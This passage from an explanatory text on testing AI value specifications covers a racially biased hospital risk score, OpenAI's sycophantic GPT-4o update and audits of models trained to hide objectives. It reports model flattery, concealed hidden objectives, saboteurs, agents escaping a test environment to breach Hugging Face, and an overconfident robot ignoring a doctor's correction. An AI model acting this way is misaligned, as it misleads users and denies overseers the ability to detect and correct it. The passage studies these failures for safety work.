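Ruth's moral judgements may be less independent of each other than these witnesses are. If she learned most of them from the same parents and teachers, twenty that agree may provide little more support than one or two. Some philosophers therefore test their principles against the judgements of the general public, which their theories haven't shaped. This helps with errors that come from philosophy, but much less with errors that almost everyone shares.

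Witnesses can make the same errors without copying each other. Suppose the two witnesses never meet, but whenever they fail to recognise the thief, they blame the only foreigner among the ten suspects. If both name the foreigner, the probability that he is guilty is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7²), or about 0.18. Each witness is still right 30 per cent of the time when someone else is guilty, but their prejudice removes most of the value of their agreement when they name the foreigner.

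### Whether evolution discredits moral judgements

Natural selection may have given nearly everyone the same biases. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the worry with a story adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection shaped our values in a similar way, by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, whether or not it was morally true.

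If such an argument succeeds, it removes support for a value without showing that the value is false. Learning that both witnesses were guessing returns the probability of Jones's guilt to its starting value of 0.10, not to zero. So even if evolution explains why people condemn Caligula, that is no evidence that he is right.

Some of these arguments target particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution discredits egoism but not impartial concern for everyone's good. François Jaquet argues that the habit of ranking humans above other animals grew out of tribalism. Others target all moral values at once. Street argued in 2006 that if moral truths were independent of our attitudes, evolution would be extremely unlikely to have led us to them. She concluded that moral truths depend on our attitudes, and so accepted that a coherent Caligula makes no mistake.

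Dale and Saad describe all these arguments as extremely controversial. Some critics say the same reasoning would discredit beliefs far beyond morality. Dale and Saad also think the arguments against all moral values are probably the weakest, because it may be more reasonable to reject an argument than to give up so many beliefs at once. The narrower arguments are easier to accept, but they need moral premises. For example, Singer's claim that it doesn't matter how long ago a way of killing became possible is itself a moral judgement, and somebody could ask where that came from too.

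If a specification is meant only to describe what someone values, the evolutionary origin of those values doesn't affect whether it is correct. Nora's taste for cake probably evolved partly because her ancestors were short of calories, but a specification that left it out would misdescribe her. Origins matter more when the specification is meant to describe what a person would value after full reflection. Dale and Saad give the example of someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. Suppose she would give up this belief if she understood how it evolved. If moral truth depends on what she would accept on reflection, then the facts about evolution count against her belief, even though on this view no moral truth exists independently of people's attitudes.

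The correction can also go too far. Dale and Saad consider an AI system that responds well in training to arguments against prejudice, such as Jaquet's. It might then discard other values with tribal roots, including the belief that friends and family matter. Most people would want it to give up the prejudice and keep valuing friends and family, but the two attitudes may have much the same evolutionary history, so the system can't decide which to discard from that history alone.

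## A hospital risk score and a ChatGPT update: outside evidence that worked and outside evidence that failed

How much a measurement can reveal about a value specification depends on how it was produced, just as the weight of the two witnesses' agreement depended on how each had come to name Jones. In 2019, researchers compared a hospital algorithm's scores with patients' diagnoses and blood tests and found a serious error. In 2025, OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small group of users, got encouraging results and launched it, but began withdrawing it three days later.

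### A score that predicts bills

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide which patients to consider for them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used of these tools. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

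The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year to produce a risk score. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients above the 55th.

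The hospital wanted to help the patients who most needed care, but the score predicted each patient's costs for the coming year. As a value specification, it gave priority to the patients with the highest predicted costs. Using cost was defensible because sicker patients usually cost more, insurers keep exact records of costs, and the programmes are partly meant to save money.

A ranking by predicted cost passes the structural checks. Every patient has a finite score, the ranking has no cycles, and swapping two patients' names changes nothing. It even passes a check that changes the race on a patient's file, because the score doesn't use race.

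### Right about costs and wrong about illness

A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If R is the score and Y the outcome, this means that

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

Black and white patients with similar risk scores had similar average costs. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

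Both results can hold at once. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a white patient but only $1,600 for a Black patient, who gets less treatment for it. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five each cost $8,000. An algorithm that correctly predicts these costs gives both patients the same priority, even though the Black patient is sicker. Leaving out race doesn't prevent this, because last year's bills already reflect the difference in treatment.

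Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. The researchers suggest other explanations, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and bias among doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors and found that those with Black doctors took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

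Improving the algorithm's cost predictions would not have removed the error. As long as hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, an algorithm that predicts spending perfectly will still rank Black patients too low.

### Diagnoses and blood tests

The researchers found this because they could link each score to the patient's health records. They counted chronic conditions from doctors' diagnoses, then looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over the past few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier medical studies suggest that differences of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6 and 30 per cent,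 respectively.

Neither measure is perfect. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count of conditions probably misses more of their illnesses, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Laboratory results could make the gap look too large if Black patients tended to have tests only once they were quite ill. Because the two measures support the same conclusion despite their different weaknesses, the finding is hard to dismiss as an artifact of record-keeping.

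The researchers simulated how the gap affected access to the programme. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This shows how many places the error affected, but not what a practical replacement for the algorithm would achieve.

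### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three algorithms using the same method, leaving out race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in the top 3 per cent, drawn from a group not used in training.

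| What the algorithm predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm does best on its own target, but the three differ by less than five percentage points in each of the first three columns. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the lowest algorithm to the highest. A hospital that compared only overall accuracy could reasonably have picked any of the three without learning how much the choice mattered.

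Outside review did not help either when the reviewers accepted cost as the target. The Society of Actuaries had measured the accuracy of ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted costs.

Doctors' judgement helped a little. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made the figure 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9 per cent.

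The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process, and the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

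The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is the best basis for enrolment. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The count also gives arthritis and kidney failure equal weight. The new target is better supported than the old one, but showing that it is right would require measuring how much different patients gain from the extra care.

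Later researchers have used the case to develop more general methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the same three targets and reports that it can identify the least biased one from small samples. The test used 1,024 patients, half Black and half white. Such a tool can compare only the targets that someone has thought to list. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients a score selects. The choice matters because an algorithm trained on costs will use any input that helps predict them, including signs that a patient has trouble getting care.

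### What regulators did next

On 25 October 2019, the day the paper was published, New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group, which sold a product called Impact Pro. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

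Federal rules adopted in 2024 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) require covered health care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The 2019 algorithm would meet that description because it used age and sex, though not race. A tool that used only past bills and diagnoses might not, although it could make the same mistake. Providers had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* noted that reorganisation and changing priorities at the Department of Health and Human Services had made the department's enforcement plans unclear.

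A new rule, described in KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), has since ended the department's use of disparate impact to judge discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another, whatever anyone intended. The hospital algorithm is a clear example, since nobody had to intend the harm and race was not an input.

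A second rule, published on 28 October 2026, loosens requirements for the software itself. According to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, developers of certified health software will no longer have to supply "source attributes" (details of how a decision tool was made and tested) or follow the previous requirements for managing its risks. Laws against discrimination and contracts with customers may still impose similar duties. But a hospital that doesn't know what a score predicts will find it harder to notice if it's the wrong thing.

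### How an agreeable ChatGPT passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains such a model on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The changes in this update included fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company now believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

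Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.50. If its share falls to 30 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65. Neither signal has changed, and the users' ratings may still help catch plainly wrong answers. The error is in how much each signal counts, as it was when the hospital gave Ben and Cleo too little weight.

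Before the launch, the update went through several kinds of test:

- Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good.
- Safety evaluations mostly looked for harm that a malicious user could cause, so they were not designed for a model that was too eager to please an ordinary one.
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new model so that the company can compare their reactions with those of other users, suggested that people liked it.
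- Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model, did not name sycophancy as a problem. Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said that it "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. It therefore had to weigh favourable figures against a vague complaint, and chose to launch because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

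The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the model. The new reward had trained the model to get thumbs up, and choices between answers also depend on what pleases people in the moment. If users tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter them and will then score better on a test based on those ratings. The tests were therefore badly suited to detecting an update that pleased users too much, though they could have detected one that users disliked.

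OpenAI began rolling out the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The company monitored the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring that weekend, so users helped expose a fault that their ratings had probably helped cause. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, and someone who enjoys a compliment may give one. After a dozen compliments, the same person may notice that the model praises everything, and can say so in words.

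OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It also said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its other tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These promises come from OpenAI's own account, which gives no figures for the original tests, so outsiders can't tell how strong the favourable results were.

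### Summaries that people preferred for the wrong reason

OpenAI researchers had met a similar problem six years earlier, in the project that also produced the sign error. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, but a count of copied sentences showed that the model was mostly copying. Ziegler and colleagues had used the same group of labellers to train the summariser and to judge it, which they called "perilous". The copying matched the labellers' taste, since they also preferred the first three sentences of the original text to the human summary in 97 per cent of cases for Reddit posts and 89 per cent for news articles. This preference might be sensible for news, because journalists often put the main points first, but it is harder to defend for Reddit posts. Copying did help to keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries from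 each source and found 26 and 29 of them accurate. Their instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying.

### Why some of these measurements helped

The cost comparison, the A/B tests and the labellers' votes all used data about real people, and all three gave good results. But each measured much the same thing that the training had targeted. The cost comparison checked whether patients who were expected to be expensive turned out to be expensive, and the A/B tests checked whether a model trained partly to win approval won it. Such tests can show that training worked, but they don't check whether the target was the right one.

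Blood tests were more informative because a patient's blood sugar doesn't depend on what her insurer paid last year. Similarly, counting copied sentences worked because a computer can find matches without judging quality, so a labeller's taste for copying couldn't influence the count. People still had to decide that so much copying was a fault, and that the programme was for sick patients rather than expensive ones.

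Agreement rates also suggest that the labellers shared a standard of their own for summaries. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two labellers agreed 46 per cent of the time, but a labeller and a researcher agreed only 38 per cent of the time. If the labellers had been applying the researchers' standard carelessly, they should have agreed more with the researchers, who were more consistent, than with one another. That happened when the task was to pick the most cheerful continuation of a story, where two labellers agreed 38 per cent of the time and a labeller and a researcher agreed 44 per cent of the time. The evidence is modest, because it comes from 100 questions per task and the figures involving researchers have a margin of about five points.

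OpenAI's expert testers also had a standard other than users' approval. They knew the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Their complaint was vague, but it could still have deserved more weight than the A/B tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all such updates are real improvements and half merely flatter users. If users approve of 90 per cent of the improvements and 85 per cent of the flattering updates, a good A/B result raises the chance that an update is a real improvement only from 50 to 51 per cent. If testers find 20 per cent of the improvements and 60 per cent of the flattering updates slightly off, their complaint then lowers that chance to 26 per cent. OpenAI would have had to estimate the real percentages from past launches.

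A good measurement also has to cover the people or behaviour that the error affects. Obermeyer and colleagues found the gap by comparing Black and white patients with the same score. Averaging the number of conditions at each score across all patients would have hidden it. OpenAI's offline evaluations covered many subjects but had no test for sycophancy. In both cases, someone had to suspect a particular kind of error before they could find it in the available data.

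A measurement can lose much of its value as a check once it becomes the target. Thumbs-up ratings were a better test of GPT-4o before OpenAI trained the model on them, although they favoured flattery even then. The same could happen if a health system ranks patients by their number of chronic conditions. A clinic that records more diagnoses will get more of its patients into the programme, whether or not they are sicker. The hospital could still check the new scores against blood tests, as long as the target didn't include blood test results.

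## What makes evidence about a value specification independent

Suppose a hospital is considering 1,000 value specifications, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong. (The numbers are invented.) A structural check passes 95 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 95 right and 540 wrong, so a specification that passes has a 95/635, or about 15 per cent, chance of being right, up from 10 per cent before the check. A failure would be more informative, since only 5 of the 365 specifications that fail are right.

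Even this small gain disappears if designers adjust every specification until it passes. If they remove cycles and cap unbounded scores without bringing the specifications closer to the target values, right and wrong ones all pass. A passing specification then has a 10 per cent chance of being right, rather than the 15 per cent it would have if designers had discarded the failures. Many methods guarantee a pass from the start. For example, any specification that ranks lotteries by their expected score will pass a coherence check.

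Now suppose the hospital compares each specification with patients' own judgements, and this outside test passes 90 per cent of the right specifications and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 90 right and 90 wrong, so a specification that passes has an even chance of being right.

| Test | Right ones that pass | Wrong ones that pass | Chance that a passing one is right |
|---|---|---|---|
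| Structural check | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| Structural check after designers adjust everything to pass | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Outside test | 90% | 10% | 50% |

If p is the initial probability that a specification is right, and r and w are the pass rates for right and wrong ones, the general formula is

P(right, given a pass) = p·r / [p·r + (1 − p)·w]

A second outside test with the same pass rates could leave 81 right specifications and 9 wrong ones, raising the probability that a passing specification is right to 90 per cent. If the same patients answer the same questions again, the same specifications pass and the probability stays at 50 per cent. If half of the 90 wrong specifications that passed the first test also pass the second, the probability rises to 64 per cent. The value of a second test therefore depends on how often it catches wrong specifications that the first test missed.

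### Judgements on new cases

A common outside test is to compare a specification with held-out cases, which designers set aside while building it. If the hospital's specification disagreed with patients on 1 per cent of cases, 300 random held-out cases would all agree with it only about 5 per cent of the time. Agreement on all 300 is therefore good evidence that errors are rare in cases of that kind. The test would expose a reversed goal at once, but it would miss a single bad state among a million, and any mistake that people make both in the held-out cases and in those used to build the specification.

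How new the cases are also matters. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to recognise when four language models were lying, using lies the models told when instructed to deceive users about simple statements. On held-out statements, the best-equipped probes had on average a 0.99 chance of ranking a random lie above a random honest reply. On other kinds of lie, such as a model denying that it knew something a dangerous user wanted to know, the average was 0.67. For one kind, two of the models' probes did no better than guessing.

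Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to recognise both the instruction to lie and lying itself. For probes that could read the models' internal activations, more training examples made them slightly worse, on average, at recognising new kinds of lie. A hospital that tested its specification only on spare questions from its own survey could similarly get a score like the 0.99 without discovering that the specification would score closer to 0.67 on other kinds of question.

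Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that when a system recognises a test, good behaviour in any finite set of tests is compatible with several different sets of values.

### Certifying a reward with a few questions

Under strict assumptions, a few well-chosen questions can show whether a robot shares a person's values in every case. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) set out to design such a test, similar to a driving test. Their main results assume a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

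Suppose a robot carries medicine through a hospital at night. The head nurse scores each delivery −1 for each minute it takes and −10 for each patient the robot wakes.

| Route | Minutes | Patients woken | Nurse's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 | −12 |
| B | 7 | 1 | −17 |
| C | 4 | 2 | −24 |
| D | 3 | 3 | −33 |

The robot scores routes by the same two features, but the nurse doesn't know its weights, −a for each minute and −c for each patient woken. She asks whether it prefers A to B and A to D. If it prefers A to B, then 12a < 7a + c, so c > 5a. If it prefers A to D, then 12a < 3a + 3c, so c > 3a. If both answers are yes, she doesn't need to ask whether it prefers A to C, which requires c > 4a. This follows from the first answer if a is zero or positive, and from the second if a is negative (the robot likes long trips).

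Brown and colleagues generalise this. For every situation, they compare the best actions under the tester's reward with each worse action, and turn each comparison into an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. They then drop the inequalities that follow from the others. If a robot's weights satisfy the rest, anything optimal under its own reward is also optimal under the tester's.

According to Theorem 1, the tester can ask for the rewards of particular states, the long-run values of states and actions, or preferences between courses of action, without seeing the weights. With k features, she needs at most k rewards, because each answer gives a linear equation in the k unknown weights. In a simulated world where robots had to cross an island without entering the water, two preference questions were enough to certify any robot that met the assumptions.

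A robot can pass without having the nurse's weights. If a = 1 and c = 6, it takes route A every night. Suppose the hospital then opens a corridor that takes four minutes and wakes one patient. The robot scores the corridor −10 and switches to it, but the nurse scores it −14 and would still choose A. Brown and colleagues prove that two questions can cover every environment with the same states and reward, but the tester must be able to build any test environment and see everything the robot would do in it.

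She must also be able to write down her own reward, and the robot must act rationally on a reward built from the same features. If the robot's reward also depends on a feature she left out, such as the number of doors it opens, its two answers don't establish that it is safe. Watching its actions can't give certainty either, because a robot that acts well once may act differently in the same situation next time.

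If the tester can't state her reward, Brown and colleagues first infer it from her preferences. In a driving simulator, the best tests built from a simulated person's preferences made no mistakes, and one had only six questions. In a small pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was right 72 per cent of the time.

### Outcomes that the specification leaves out

Another way to check a specification is to look at outcomes it doesn't mention, as the researchers did when they compared the hospital's cost-based scores with blood tests. The specification V from the first example gives every cured patient a score of 1. The hospital could ask these patients a year later whether they would choose the same treatment again. If many say no because an operation cured them but left them in pain, "cured" covers outcomes that patients value very differently. Held-out cases that described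 patients only as cured, unchanged, ill or dead could not reveal this difference.

Omitted outcomes deserve attention because strong optimisation can sacrifice them, as it did with content diversity in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system. But someone has to show that the outcome matters and that the specification affected it. For example, patients might regret an operation because the staff were rude rather than because of the specification. The hospital also can't learn from an outcome that nobody thought to record.

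### A second method with different errors

The hospital could also measure the same values in two ways. Psychologists have long tested their measurements this way, and Campbell and Fiske (1959) explain what the results should look like in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should agree (convergent validity), and a measurement should differ from measurements of other traits (discriminant validity).

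One of their examples comes from a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, who measured schoolchildren's personalities through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The table gives correlations for two of the traits, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The figure for a measurement paired with itself is its reliability.

| | Courtesy (classmates) | Honesty (classmates) | Courtesy (word test) | Honesty (word test) |
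|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy (classmates) | 0.82 | | | |
| Honesty (classmates) | 0.74 | 0.80 | | |
| Courtesy (word test) | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.28 | |
| Honesty (word test) | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The two methods correlate only weakly for courtesy (0.13) and honesty (0.12), so convergent validity is low. Discriminant validity is also low. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlate far more strongly with their ratings of honesty (0.74) than with the courtesy test, and the courtesy test correlates slightly more strongly with classmates' ratings of honesty than with their ratings of courtesy. Perhaps the children mostly recorded how much they liked one another. Someone who saw only their ratings might conclude that polite children are honest.

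The word test is unreliable, which would lower its correlations even if it measured the right traits. The standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This raises the agreement between methods to about 0.27 for courtesy and 0.22 for honesty, but it also raises the 0.74 to 0.91, so the pattern remains.

The hospital could apply the same checks by asking patients to value chronic pain and deafness using both the gambles between cure and death and the time trade-offs described earlier. In the gambles, a cautious patient demands a high chance of a cure for either condition, so both get high scores. If patients' scores for pain agree across the two methods, and agree more closely than their scores for pain and deafness do within the gambles, the hospital has some evidence that it is measuring their views on pain and not just their caution.

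Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, and many comparisons fall in between. Gambles and time trade-offs are only moderately different, since both rely on what a patient believes. If Dana, the nurse in an earlier example, wrongly thinks a painkiller is addictive, both methods will record that she doesn't want it.

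### Planted errors and the search for them

The history of a specification can reveal errors that can't be seen in its form. OpenAI's engineers might have found the flipped sign in a log of code changes before anyone read the model's output. But a careful process can still produce a wrong result, for instance if a hospital accurately records a false belief that most of its patients share.

Researchers can test how well auditors use such evidence by planting an error and asking other people to look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to hide these beliefs. The model's hidden objective was to exploit these supposed preferences.

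*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of auditors discovered the objective without being told what to look for. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with access to the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts and read the replies failed. This suggests that access matters, though the teams may also have differed in skill.

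AI agents can repeat the game many times from the same starting point. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal computations were both key to success. The researchers had used the game to develop the agents, so these figures may be too high.

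Sheshadri and colleagues tested more kinds of error. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An auditing agent that could only chat with the models included the right behaviour among its ten guesses in 35.5 per cent of runs. This rose to 58.0 per cent with the most helpful extra tool, which had another language model write many document openings for the audited model to complete.

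That tool worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, with a success rate above 80 per cent. Another tool made the audited model write the user's side of a conversation. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and with this tool it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in nearly every run, although it had rarely done so by chatting with the model. Both tools can make a model reproduce material like its training data, so they offer some evidence of how it was trained even when auditors can't see the data.

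The tools hardly helped with models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger concealment training, and average success on these was 22.2 per cent. If one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the audit never raises a false alarm, a clean result from an audit that catches 58 per cent of such models lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10 to about 4.5 per cent. If the audit catches only 22.2 per cent, a clean result lowers the probability to about 8 per cent. The actual rate of false alarms is unknown because all 56 models had a hidden behaviour.

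In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an automated one correctly identified three saboteurs and two harmless models. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the saboteurs, because its overall scores and summaries lost the evidence in individual conversations. Three saboteurs is a small sample, since a method that caught only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty. The researchers also hadn't trained these models to conceal what they were doing.

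Planted errors may be easier to find than errors that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results depend on how researchers trained the altered models and may not carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. An auditor can also miss an error by testing on the wrong text. *Diff Mining* tests a tool that compares the words two versions of a model predict. The tool revealed a false belief about colour words in Spanish answers when the researchers ran it on Spanish or multilingual text, and a different belief, about writing probabilities as odds, when they ran it on school maths problems.

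The most useful kind of access depends on the error. Goyal and colleagues found that more queries help more than seeing inside the model when measuring whether its decisions favour one group, because the bias shows in the decisions themselves. But if a developer secretly reports the model's response to a different question, an auditor who sees only yes-or-no decisions can't detect the switch, however many queries she makes. The model's internal activations can reveal it.

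The company under audit can also affect what auditors can find. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers were limited to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. If OpenAI had overlooked a problem when agreeing on the questions, the researchers could easily have missed it too.

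### When the outside standard is wrong

Each of these tests compares a specification with something that could also be wrong. Brown and colleagues assume that the tester's reward is correct. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues similarly that, in training, reward models, preference data and written principles shift the problem to the specification itself. The hospital could check its specification against a survey and the survey against interviews, but it would still need a reason to trust the interviews.

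Evidence can still be useful even though this regress rules out a proof that starts from nothing. The outside test in the opening example passed one wrong specification in ten and still raised the probability from 10 to 50 per cent. The hospital can also roughly estimate a test's error rate by trying it on cases where the answer is hardly in doubt, such as whether a painless cure is better than death. The test may do worse on difficult cases.

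One reply to the regress is to use several standards that are likely to make different errors. Campbell and Fiske compare a single measurement to looking with one eye into a distorted room built to look normal from that spot. Many differently shaped rooms would look the same from there, and a second viewpoint rules out most of them. When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske advise considering whether one or both have failed, or whether the trait is actually more than one thing. A patient who says in interviews that they value independence but always chooses the supervised ward may have answered one of the questions badly, or "independence" may cover two different wishes.

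Adding standards can't remove an error that they all share. Suppose 45 of the 900 wrong specifications contain a prejudice that every available judge holds. Even if further tests kept all 100 right specifications and removed the other 855 wrong ones, the probability that a remaining specification was right would be only 100/145, or 69 per cent. To raise it further, the hospital would need evidence not influenced by the prejudice.

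Another reply is to build systems that remain uncertain about their goal and let people correct them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Brown and colleagues describe, a person and a robot both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to pay attention to what the person does.

Suppose a hospital robot estimates that its plan has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 to patients and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 8 − 4 = 4. If it first asks a doctor who approves every good plan and stops every bad one, the expected value is 8. If the doctor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the expected value is 6.8, and asking is better than going ahead as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time.

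But this incentive disappears if the robot becomes too confident. At 99 per cent certainty, the robot estimates that going ahead is worth 9.7 and that asking the doctor who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth about 8.9. If its confidence comes from a mistaken account of how people's choices reflect their values, it will ignore her when it most needs correcting. The possibilities it considers must also include the truth. If none of them gives any weight to pain, the robot must explain her objections to painful treatments in some other way, perhaps by deciding that she is unreliable.

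Designers can reduce their reliance on the robot's judgement by giving people a way to stop it whatever it believes, or by limiting how hard it optimises, as a quantilizer does. They still need outside tests. Cooperative methods aim to bring the robot's values closer to the person's over time, but Brown and colleagues point out that these methods give no way to check whether they have succeeded. OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, but some mistakes, such as an unnecessary operation in a hospital, can't be undone, so correction also has to come in time.
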